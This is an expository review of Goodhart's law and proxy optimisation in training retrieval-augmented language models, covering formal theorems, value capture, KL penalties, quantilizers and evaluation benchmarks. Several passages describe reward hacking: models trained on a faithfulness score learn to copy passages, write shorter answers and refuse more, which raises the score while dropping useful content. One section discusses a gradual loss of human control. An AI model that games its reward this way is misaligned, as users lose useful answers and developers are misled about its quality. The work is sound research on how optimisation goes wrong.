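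To illustrate the causal variant of Goodhart's law, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are longer. A system that chooses answers for their length will then get longer answers but not more informative ones.

The usual example of the adversarial variant is a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant use "cobra effect" for cases where an incentive leads someone to raise the metric in a way its designer hadn't considered. When a model is rewarded for faithfulness, copying from the retrieved text follows this pattern, although it requires no intent to cheat.

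The variants often occur together, and their consequences differ in severity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure further has no effect on the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the goal and the measure differ by a very large amount.

### A model of the neglected attributes

Noise and gaming are not necessary for a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a proxy that measures some attributes perfectly and leaves out the rest. Their model has four parts:

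- **Attributes.** A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and people care about every one of them. Each attribute has a floor, b_i, below which it can't fall.
- **Utility.** The value of a state to people, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises.
- **Constraint.** A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, improving one attribute means giving up some of another.
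- **Proxy.** A machine receives a score that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of them. The machine changes the world step by step until the score is as high as it can go, or grows without limit.

Theorem 1 states that if this process settles at some state s\*, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its floor.

The proof is short. Suppose that an omitted attribute k is still above its floor at s\*. The machine can lower it by a small amount ε, which frees some resources, and use them to raise an attribute j that the proxy includes by a small amount δ. The new state is

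s′ = s\* − ε · e_k + δ · e_j

where e_k and e_j stand for one unit of each attribute. The score ignores k and rises with j, so s′ scores higher than s\*. The process therefore can't have settled at s\*.

The machine gives up the omitted attribute because that attribute has no weight, so even the smallest gain in the score outweighs any amount of it. This argument doesn't require the machine to be hostile to the attribute.

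As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, the result may not even be bad. If the floor is tolerable, people may be content with an attribute that sits on it. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which optimisation is certain to be very costly:

1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the possible states with at least a given utility form a compact set, whatever that utility is.
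2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

For any level of utility, however low, there is then a floor low enough that optimisation will bring utility down to that level or below. This is true for every proxy that leaves out at least one attribute and every method of optimisation.

The proof extends the same exchange. Among the possible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If an omitted attribute in that state is above its minimum, lowering it slightly makes room to raise an included one, which produces a state with a higher score. No state with utility of at least u can match that score, so a machine that maximises the proxy must end in a state with utility below u.

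Diminishing returns are one way to meet the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much people gain from a little more of attribute i, relative to the resources it uses:

sensitivity = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

The condition holds if this ratio never rises as the attribute grows and eventually falls towards zero. In other words, the more people already have of something, the less it is worth giving up other things to get more of it. This result assumes that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and that every attribute always uses at least some minimum of resources per unit.

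### The example in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. The example has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being.

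Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6). The table shows one possible path from there.

| State | Sum of squares | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 80 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 90 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 100 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 100 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 100 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

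At first, the system can use spare resources to raise revenue and engagement without lowering anything else. Once these resources run out, raising revenue and engagement further means lowering diversity and well-being, but utility still increases for a while because revenue and engagement are still the lower two. When all four equal 5, utility reaches 20, the highest value the constraint allows.

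After that, the trade-off gets steadily worse. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the omitted attributes fall by about one unit for each unit the proxy gains, but at (7, 7, 1, 1) they fall by about seven. The last step in the table raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86.

A developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout. Early tests against people's real preferences would also be reassuring, because utility at first rises with the proxy, from 16 to 20. The results from light optimisation are correct, but the developer can't tell from them where utility will peak.

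The loss in this example is limited because, with floors at zero, final utility can't fall below 14.1. A system that began at (1, 1, 1, 1) would end up better off than it started, though still well short of 20.

The severity of a loss in real answers depends on how the answer fails. An answer can't be less than 0% complete, so leaving everything out does limited harm, at least when the reader can look elsewhere. Confident advice to take a dangerous dose can do far more harm than a good answer would have done good.

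Training also stops well before the theoretical end point. The model that Pham and colleagues trained with plain GRPO still gave some of the expected short answers, even though its reward came close to the maximum.

### Three kinds of loss

The example contains two different losses. The first occurs because the proxy score is the same for states with different utilities. The states (5, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 1, 1) both score 10, but their utilities are 20 and 12. Someone who chooses between them by score is as likely to pick the worse state as the better one. This loss can occur without any optimisation pressure.

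In moving from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (7, 7, 1, 1), the system raises its proxy score by 4 by giving up a total of 8 in diversity and well-being, which the proxy omits. This happens only when there is both scarcity and optimisation pressure, and it gets worse as the pressure increases.

In a third kind of loss, people who work with a score for long enough may begin to care about the score instead of the attributes it omits. In the other two kinds, someone still cares about those attributes and could object to losing them.

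*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they hadn't walked enough steps that day. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Their fitness trackers gave them a clear number for their steps but none for the opera or the dinners.

Nguyen calls this value capture, and defines it in three parts:

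1. A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or still developing.
2. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often as a number.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning.

Using a number as a guide is not value capture. Someone might count steps for a few months, then ask whether they feel healthier, and change or drop the target if they don't. They are still judging the target by their wider idea of health.

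Law school rankings show how value capture differs from an ordinary bad incentive. Nguyen draws on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the effects of the *US News & World Report* rankings. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, such as academic research or service to a local community. Afterwards, schools that kept to a distinctive mission fell in the rankings, then lost donations and student interest. Administrators could chase the rankings reluctantly and still believe in their school's mission. But most prospective students, according to Espeland and Sauder, came to care about the rankings directly and assumed that the highest-ranked school was the best.

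The Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, is another of Nguyen's examples. Its creators published it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. Prestige is also an incentive and may explain some of this, but the example shows that a warning published with a number may have little effect.

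Nguyen uses the term "application capture" for cases where people still describe their values as they always did but apply them through a metric. An academic may sincerely claim to seek truth and understanding, yet judge each article by how often it is cited. A team building an assistant could likewise call its aim helpfulness but count any release with a higher faithfulness score as an improvement. Adding another metric might not help that team much, because its members no longer feel that anything is missing.

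Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong. A clear target motivates people and makes their success easy to explain to others, and many people buy fitness trackers for that reason. Nguyen objects to people adopting outside values without adapting them, not to the values coming from outside, since people learn most of their values from others. Nguyen took up rock climbing with the usual aim of mastering ever harder climbs and was miserable, but enjoyed it after aiming for graceful movement instead. Someone captured by the difficulty scale would not have made that change.

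This is a good argument for reviewing a metric, but it applies less well to standards meant to restrain people. A climber who changes the goal harms nobody, whereas a company that changes its definition of a good answer may be dropping the test its product fails. A fixed external measure can protect users from that.

### Getting what one can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) applies the concern to society as a whole. Its first half describes a failure in which machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure". This failure is slower than the familiar picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system takes its creators by surprise.

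*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the reasoning before disputing how likely the outcome is. Goals that are easy to measure are generally easier to optimise, and the gap is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. As AI becomes more powerful, it advances measurable goals faster than others, until people have pursued the measurable ones well past the point where they matched what anyone wanted.

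The comparison with people is plausible, because an employee can act on a vague request to be helpful without a score, while a training algorithm needs some signal for every answer. Developers can reduce this difference by having people or other models judge overall quality, but they can judge only what they can notice.

Christiano addresses that limit in a discussion below the essay, where he says developers could probably prevent obvious disasters by training systems to act in ways that produce videos people rate as acceptable. But the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for the raters to understand. Votes on AI search results show a mild form of this. Voters gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones, but anyone could have found the problem by opening the source.

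The researcher Carl Shulman doubts that such a half-failed state would last. He argues that people whose AI systems served them fairly well would use them to build better ones and to undo damage such as manipulation from maximising clicks, but that if people had already lost the power to reverse such damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano's own median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe by getting AI systems to try to do what people want. The two disagree mainly about what happens if that effort only partly succeeds, and experiments on a single reward can't settle it.

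## When is it safe to optimise an incomplete measure?

Raising an incomplete score can make people better off, at least for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe where a system ends up if it optimises one fixed score without limit. Developers usually stop earlier and can change the score, so they need to know when a higher score still means a better result.

### Room to improve

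In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Their total value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. People can measure only happiness, so the proxy is x.

At (2, 2) the system has slack, or unused resources, so it can raise x from 2 to 4 while y stays at 2, and value rises from 4 to 6. To raise x further, it has to give up beauty. Cutting y from 2 to 0 raises x only from 4 to about 4.25, so value falls from 6 to about 4.25.

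| Start | Value at the start | Highest x with y held constant | Highest x at any cost to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |

Unlimited optimisation therefore leaves people slightly better off if they start at (2, 2) and much worse off if they start at (3, 3). Holding y constant helps from either starting point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in general. Suppose a machine keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, and the proxy is people's own utility function with those levels filled in. The proxy then equals utility in every state the machine can reach, so raising the proxy also raises utility. This is difficult in practice because someone has to hold the omitted attributes constant without being able to measure them.

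Neth mainly objects that compactness, the original model's condition for certain loss, doesn't identify the right cases. The example satisfies it, yet people who start at (2, 2) gain, because beauty can't fall below zero. Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly do damage in those cases too.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. By Theorem 1, all omitted attributes end at their floors, so when the condition holds, maximising the proxy must leave people worse off than before. The start at (2, 2) doesn't meet this condition, but the start at (3, 3) does, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

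Even from (2, 2), optimising the proxy gives a result about 2.4 below the best possible, which is 6.64 with x and y both at 3.32. People should give up at most that much to measure and pursue the true value instead.

Sometimes people would give up the omitted attribute anyway. If resources limit x + y to at most 5 and value is x + 2y, a system that maximises y alone also reaches the highest possible value.

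### Qualities that rise together

An incomplete score is also safe to optimise as long as the qualities it omits improve along with the one it measures. For example, Roit and colleagues' one-sentence summaries captured the important points more often as they became better supported.

However, the correlation has to hold under optimisation. Neth considers a case where people care only about x, but the system maximises y because the two were correlated in the past. Theorem 1 still applies, so if x and y compete for resources, x ends at its minimum. The past correlation came from states in which nobody was maximising y.

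*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a bound on how much a proxy can cost. Let f(x) be the true value of an option and g(x) its proxy score on the same scale. If x\* is the best option and x̂ the one with the highest score, a slightly simplified version of the bound is

f(x\*) − f(x̂) ≤ [f(x\*) − g(x\*)] + max [g(x) − f(x)]

Let x\* be the best option and x̂ the option with the highest proxy score. Choosing x̂ instead of x\* loses at most the amount by which the proxy underrates x\* plus the largest amount by which it overrates any option, because x̂ scores at least as high as x\* on the proxy.

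If a faithfulness score underrated the best answer by 0.05 and overrated no answer by more than 0.10, the highest-scoring answer would be at most 0.15 worse than the best one. But the answer "A film was made." can score 1 and be worth almost nothing to the reader. A single answer like this makes the bound nearly useless, even if the score is accurate on ordinary answers.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a system that controls two railway switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. A proxy can match the first three ratings and still give the crash a 1, so a system that maximises the proxy will crash the trains.

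They also prove a general version for a world that varies continuously within fixed limits. In this version, a proxy passes a test if it stays within some tolerance of people's values in all but a tiny share of sampled states. However strict the test, some proxy passes it but scores highest at the worst possible state, on a spike so narrow that sampling is unlikely to find it. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a proxy isn't natural, and that they show only that it exists, not that training is likely to produce it. In RAG, though, models can already write the overrated answers.

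### Choosing what to measure, and when to change it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 3 guarantees improvement even when the omitted attributes can change. Besides compactness, it has four assumptions:

- **Shape.** Utility is a smooth concave function and resource use a smooth convex one, so gains tend to diminish and costs tend to rise.
- **Choice of attributes.** The proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state, which means those that add the most utility for the resources they use. It values them as people would if the other attributes stayed where they are.
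- **Efficiency.** The machine makes no unnecessary changes. No other possible state has at least as high a proxy score while changing some attribute less and none more.
- **Distance.** The machine stays within a certain neighbourhood of its starting state.

Any state that the machine can reach under these conditions with a higher proxy score also has higher utility. An efficient machine lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for a measured one. Because the measured attributes are more sensitive, each unit of resources does more good after the move. Further away, the sensitivities may be in a different order, so the guarantee no longer holds.

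Efficiency is essential because, without it, a machine might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without efficiency, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately.

Theorem 3 also explains why the content recommender does well at first. Because resource use is a sum of squares, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the starting state (2, 2, 6, 6), the sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so a proxy containing revenue and engagement is the right choice. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four are equally sensitive, and beyond that point the proxy contains the two least sensitive attributes.

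The natural remedy is to change the proxy as the state changes. In the interactive version of the model, people review the machine at regular intervals and again choose the J most sensitive attributes. If the machine changes the state at a speed of at most ε and people review it every δ units of time, the state can move at most ε · δ between reviews. As long as that distance lies within the safe neighbourhood, an efficient machine improves utility at every stage. The guarantee lasts until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, and the state at that point may be well short of the best possible one.

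To reach the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine revision with holding attributes in place. At each stage the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine keeps the rest constant. Starting from the over-optimised state (7, 7, 1, 1), it could first trade revenue against well-being:

(7, 7, 1, 1) → (5, 7, 1, 5) → (5, 5, 5, 5)

Utility rises from 16 to 18. Trading engagement against diversity then raises it to 20, the maximum.

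Neth doubts that anyone could carry out this procedure. It requires people to measure every attribute at some point, know how much each one matters in the current state, and hold the others constant. People use a proxy because they can't do these things.

Neth's alternative, "chill optimization", needs less information. People build the best proxy they can, optimise it until things start to get worse, and then try to build a better one. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling. That can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have another cause. Value may also fall as soon as optimisation begins. But the procedure is realistic for a team that can have competent judges regularly assess a model's answers.

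### Every attribute, but the wrong weights

Neth also notes that the model is limited to proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy might instead include every attribute people care about but combine them too simply, for example by adding up x and y when one matters more than the other.

Cross and colleagues take up this suggestion and find that a complete list of attributes isn't enough. In their example, people value 2a + b and the system maximises a + 2b. The damage depends on which combinations are possible. If the limit is a + b ≤ 10, the system chooses (0, 10), which is worth 10 to people, while the best choice for them, (10, 0), is worth 20. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 100, it chooses about (4.5, 8.9), which is worth 17.9 out of a possible 22.4.

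Their Theorem 6.1 gives the exact condition under which a proxy of this kind can do serious harm. The theorem assumes that the set of possible states is bounded, and that human value and the proxy are both continuous and rise with every attribute. The frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. For any level η, unlimited optimisation of some such proxy will push human value down to η or lower if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people.

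For example, an AI system running a restaurant might have two goals, serving many meals and satisfying customers, and measure both accurately. It can buy better ingredients for fewer meals or cheaper ingredients for more. Some proxy that rises with both attributes is highest at the end of the frontier where the system serves the most meals and customers get no satisfaction.

The theorem is also somewhat reassuring. A system that values every attribute ends on the frontier, so it wastes nothing. It can reach the worst possible state only if no other state is better or worse than that one on every attribute, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but unnatural. As with the railway, they show that harmful weights exist without showing that such weights are common.

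Weights are easy to get wrong when a score rewards a means as if it were an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an agent that must pass through an unpleasant step to reach a rare goal. Suppose the step is worth −1 and the goal 100, and the agent then waits about 100 turns before it can try again. Repeating the cycle earns just under 1 per turn. If the proxy gives the step 5 points because it leads to the goal, the agent can collect 5 points per turn by staying there forever, but the true result is −1 per turn, the worst available.

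This is possible because the goal is hard to repeat and the step towards it is easy to repeat. Faithfulness is somewhat like such a step. Readers want support largely because it makes an answer easier to check and more likely to be true, and a model can produce any number of supported sentences without giving a useful answer.

### Limiting the pressure

If nobody can write a complete score with the right weights, developers can still limit how hard they optimise it. The usual tool is the KL penalty, which for a model's original behaviour P₀ and new behaviour P equals

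KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / P₀(y))

If training maximises λ times the average score minus this penalty, the ideal result is

P(y) ∝ P₀(y) · e^(λ · score(y))

where λ is the optimisation pressure. Suppose a model originally takes a shortcut in one answer out of 1,000. The shortcut scores 1.00 and all other answers score 0.85. With λ = 10, the shortcut appears in 0.4% of answers. With λ = 50 it appears in 64%, and with λ = 100 in nearly all of them. The same penalty can thus look adequate in one training run and fail in a slightly more ambitious one.

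Limited optimisation pressure can be better than none. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under any limit on how much information a proxy can contain about what people want, some proxy and some level of pressure improve on the starting point. The proof requires only that some of the best policies available without any information may turn out better than others. It doesn't show a developer which proxy to use or when to stop.

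They show that, without such a limit, a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe, unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information. The result is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or only about those in the same group, whereas people's preferences are highly structured.

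*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* was an early measurement, on GPT-3 models, of how output quality changes as a model is optimised harder against a proxy. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgement and optimised against smaller models trained to imitate it. As they optimised harder, the scores from the large model first rose and then fell. The experiment shows that a best stopping point can exist, but finding it required the judgement that the proxy was meant to replace.

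A KL penalty can fail completely if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose the chance that the score overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t². Overratings of at least a million then occur once in 10¹² answers. A model that gives such an answer one time in 1,000, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 1,000. The KL penalty is at most

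0.001 · ln(10¹²) ≈ 0.028

The model has barely changed, and its answers may be no better. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, achieving the same gain through this shortcut would incur a penalty of about 1,000 rather than a small one.

KL penalties have disappointed in RAG for a different reason, since a support score lies between 0 and 1 and can't rise by 1,000. In RAG, harmful shortcuts are close to the model's ordinary behaviour. Models already write short answers and refusals, so writing more of them, as Qwen3.5-9B did under the KL penalty, requires only a small change.

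Quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016 and Cross and colleagues recommend, limit optimisation pressure in another way. A quantilizer ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If it draws from a model's ordinary answers, no answer can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. With q = 0.1, a dangerous error that occurs in one ordinary answer out of 1,000 can occur in at most one out of 100. A system that always chose the highest-scoring answer might make that error every time.

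Quantilizers protect against rare disasters, but the shortcuts in RAG are common and mild. If a tenth of a model's ordinary answers are mostly copied, and those answers score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose only from them.

### Which conditions does RAG meet?

RAG does have slack, which makes a harmless improvement possible but doesn't steer training towards it. Authored-Sentence Credit made Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences more reliable and also increased the number of supported ones, so the original model had room to improve on both at once. But Pham and colleagues found that plain GRPO, starting from the same model, mostly taught it to copy.

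The plain reward probably failed the conditions of Theorem 3 as well. Before training, the model's answers on ASQA were already well supported but contained fewer than half of the expected short answers. Readers would probably have gained more from the missing answers than from further support, which suggests that the reward measured the less sensitive attribute. The training was hardly efficient either, since the answers shrank even though no length limit required it.

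The developers also could not rely on support and usefulness rising together, as the two did in one-sentence summaries, because a model can drop whole sentences from a longer answer.

Revising the proxy is the easiest condition for developers to meet. Authored-Sentence Credit is one such revision, and a reward for appropriate refusals would be a sensible next one. Each time, someone has to notice which quality has fallen, because the training score doesn't show it.

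## How can a system be evaluated so that usefulness is not lost?

Developers can notice that usefulness is falling only if they measure it alongside faithfulness. They also have to decide how much each quality counts, which depends on what people use the system for.

### How strict should a system be?

An unsupported claim, an omission and a refusal do different amounts of harm in different uses. The table gives one reasonable judgement for each of four uses.

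| Use | Unsupported claim | Omission | Refusal | Sensible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or clinical lookup | Severe: a lawyer may cite a rule that doesn't exist | Severe: a missing exception can reverse the answer | Mild: professionals have other references | State only what the passages support, and quote exact wording |
| Customer-service bot | Moderate: the company may have to honour a false promise | Moderate: the customer has to ask again | Moderate: a member of staff has to take over | Be strict about prices, deadlines and rights, and allow general tips |
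| Tutor | Moderate: the student may not notice, though models know most school subjects well | Severe: a missing step can leave the student stuck | Severe: the student may give up | Use the textbook where it fits, and explain freely |
| Research assistant | Mild in early exploration, severe in a finished paper | Severe: a missing contrary study can bias the conclusion | Mild: the researcher can search elsewhere | Separate the sources' findings from the model's suggestions |

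A tutor should answer at much lower confidence than a clinical lookup system, because clinical errors can do serious harm and a tutor's refusals do some harm to the student. But strictness alone doesn't make a clinical lookup safe, because an answer that quotes the right dose and leaves out the warning about kidney disease is perfectly faithful to its source and could still harm a patient.

Users also care more about reliability in some subjects than in others. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Knowing when the chatbot was unsure mattered to 79% of them for health advice, 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday needs such as recipes. But developers can't count on users to check more carefully when more is at stake. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), only a quarter of participants described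 considering the likely consequences of an error when deciding whether to check an answer.

### Marking what the passages do not support

A model can also add background knowledge from memory and label it as such. For example, the advice about vinegar for cloudy glasses could appear under the words "Not from the manual", so the owner knows the manufacturer hasn't endorsed it.

This works only if the marks are right. Suppose software adds them using a checker that catches 67% of unsupported claims, the rate Hobbs and Hinson found for two commercial products. A third of the additions from memory would appear unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on finding the claims a model is unsure of, warns that readers may reasonably assume someone has checked unhighlighted text. An unmarked error could therefore be more convincing than the same error in an answer with no marks.

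Most of the evidence on how readers respond to marks concerns marks for confidence or accuracy rather than support. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, either unmarked or with a confidence level, source icons or both. The marks slightly affected people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever mark they saw.

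Part of the problem is that confidence is ambiguous. In eight interviews, Warren and colleagues found that some people read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was right or came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. "Not from the manual" is easier to interpret because it describes a claim's origin instead of a degree of certainty.

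Marks can also raise trust without improving judgement. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tested six ways of showing how accurate an answer was, and all six made people trust the model more than unmarked text did. People who had trusted the unmarked answer lowered their ratings after seeing the marks, while those who had distrusted it raised theirs. This may reflect better judgement, or only the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the middle when people rate something again. In *HoT* (2025), students checked answers about 15 seconds faster when highlights linked the answers to facts in the question, but the highlights also made students more inclined to believe them. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

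Readers benefit more when they open the sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes 11 cases in which people answered correctly after ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, and in seven of them they had checked sources. But people still repeated ChatGPT's error in four of the 30 cases where they checked sources.

Marked additions are therefore reasonable for low-risk advice, such as trying vinegar. But marking does little to protect readers from a dangerous claim, because many will act on a dose whether or not it is marked.

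### Requiring an answer to address the request

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, introduced a test that requires more than faithfulness. It has 1,719 prompts, each with a document and an instruction to answer only from that document. Language-model judges make two decisions about each response:

- **Eligibility:** whether it adequately addresses the user's request.
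- **Grounding:** whether the document supports every claim that needs support.

A response counts as accurate only if the document supports it and it answers the user's question. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this, but the response does not count as accurate because it gives no reasons for the fall.

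Disqualifying such responses lowered scores by 1–5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The rule was deliberately lenient, since all three judges had to reject a response to disqualify it. The published error rates imply that, on a separate test set, the individual judges missed 63% to 81% of the responses they should have rejected, so requiring all three to agree would have caught at most 19%. The eligibility test therefore removes the emptiest answers but cannot replace a measure of completeness.

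*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which has the same prompts but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. This version is one of a suite of four tests, and the overall score is the average of the four. The table shows selected results from December 2025, before the release of today's leading models.

| Model | Grounding | Questions from memory | Overall |
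|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 68.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 51.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro came first on the overall average but only fourth on grounding, so the average would mislead a developer choosing a model for a document assistant.

The judges also make many errors. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and the published rates imply that 68 were not fully grounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68. GPT-5 caught 46, but it also rejected 69 of the 252 grounded responses.

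A response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim, so a model can raise its score by writing less, as long as the response remains eligible. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being grounded, a response with five claims passes 90% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 67%.

The suite's image test handles this better. For each question, people list the essential facts, and a response must cover them without contradicting anything known. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.7% against 58.8%) but covered the essential facts less often (59.9% against 67.7%). Their combined scores were close, at 44.1% and 46.9%, so a developer needs the separate figures to see what to improve in each model.

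### Predicting whether an answer has support

Many systems can decline a question or try another method if they know that an answer lacks support. Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, therefore ask a system for two things, an answer and a prediction of whether the passages support it. If T is the number of supported answers that the system correctly predicts to be supported, then

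precision = T / (all answers that it predicts to be supported)

recall = T / (all questions that the passages can answer)

Suppose the passages contain answers to 80 of 100 questions. A system marks 60 of its answers as supported, and the passages do support 54 of them. Its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 54/80, or about 0.68. A more cautious system that marks only ten answers as supported, all correctly, has a precision of 1.00 but a recall of about 0.13, so it would rank higher if precision were the only measure.

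Recall can be low for two reasons. Suppose the first system wrote 72 supported answers but recognised only 54 of them:

recall = (72/80) · (54/72) = 0.90 · 0.75 ≈ 0.68

Most of the loss comes from failing to recognise good answers, so this team should improve the prediction before the writing.

Filice and colleagues also tested how much a system gains by acting on the prediction. On biomedical questions, half of which the passages couldn't answer, they replaced answers that seemed unsupported with answers from the model's memory. Accuracy rose by about 10% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but two small Falcon models gained almost nothing. On two other datasets, where the passages answered about 82% of the questions, most models gained little or nothing.

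Checking an answer after the model had written it generally worked better than judging beforehand whether the passages were sufficient. But the questions were all factual, with one right answer. In a long answer, the passages may support some claims and not others, so a single yes-or-no prediction isn't enough.

### Finding which part of an answer failed

*Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) splits questions with several parts into facets, smaller questions that each need their own evidence. A model answers each facet in three modes: strictly from the retrieved passages, from the passages and memory together, and from memory alone. If it succeeds only with the passages, retrieval helped. If it fails in strict mode but succeeds from memory, restricting it to the passages prevented a correct answer.

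They also combined the facet answers into full answers and scored how much the wording of each overlapped with a reference answer, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Questions | Model | Strict | Passages and memory | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, complex | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.176 | 0.357 | 0.340 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.089 | 0.161 | 0.127 |
| HotpotQA, hard | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.473 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
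| | GPT-4o mini | 0.411 | 0.609 | 0.427 |

In all four rows, strict mode did worse than having no passages, and the freer mode did best. These are older models, and the scoring penalizes strict mode because a refusal scores zero even when the passages lack the answer. The average also hides losses, as Elchafei and colleagues report that about 30% of questions got worse answers in the freer mode, although their summary attaches the same figure to a different comparison.

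They conclude that models ignore relevant evidence much more often than retrieval fails to find it, in 28.4% of medical facets against 7.0%. This conclusion is uncertain because they infer that a model ignored the evidence when strict mode fails and another mode succeeds. Strict mode may have been right to decline, since a passage can be on the right topic without containing the answer.

Some facets also reveal the answer. For the HotpotQA question about which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy, one facet is whether Billy Vessels won it. The method is still useful for diagnosis, as long as the facets don't contain the answers.

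### Why a retrieval score is not enough

Improving a RAG system's search may not make its answers more faithful. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested this by varying eight stages of a RAG system, including how it splits documents, ranks passages and checks evidence. They scored retrieval by how highly the system ranked the relevant documents, and faithfulness with RAGAS. Across matching configurations, retrieval scores and faithfulness scores were essentially uncorrelated (r = −0.01, p = 0.91).

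This makes sense because a model can faithfully report the wrong passages, or receive the right ones and add unsupported claims. Retrieval depended most on how the system represented and enriched the text, while faithfulness depended most on how it rewrote the question and checked the evidence.

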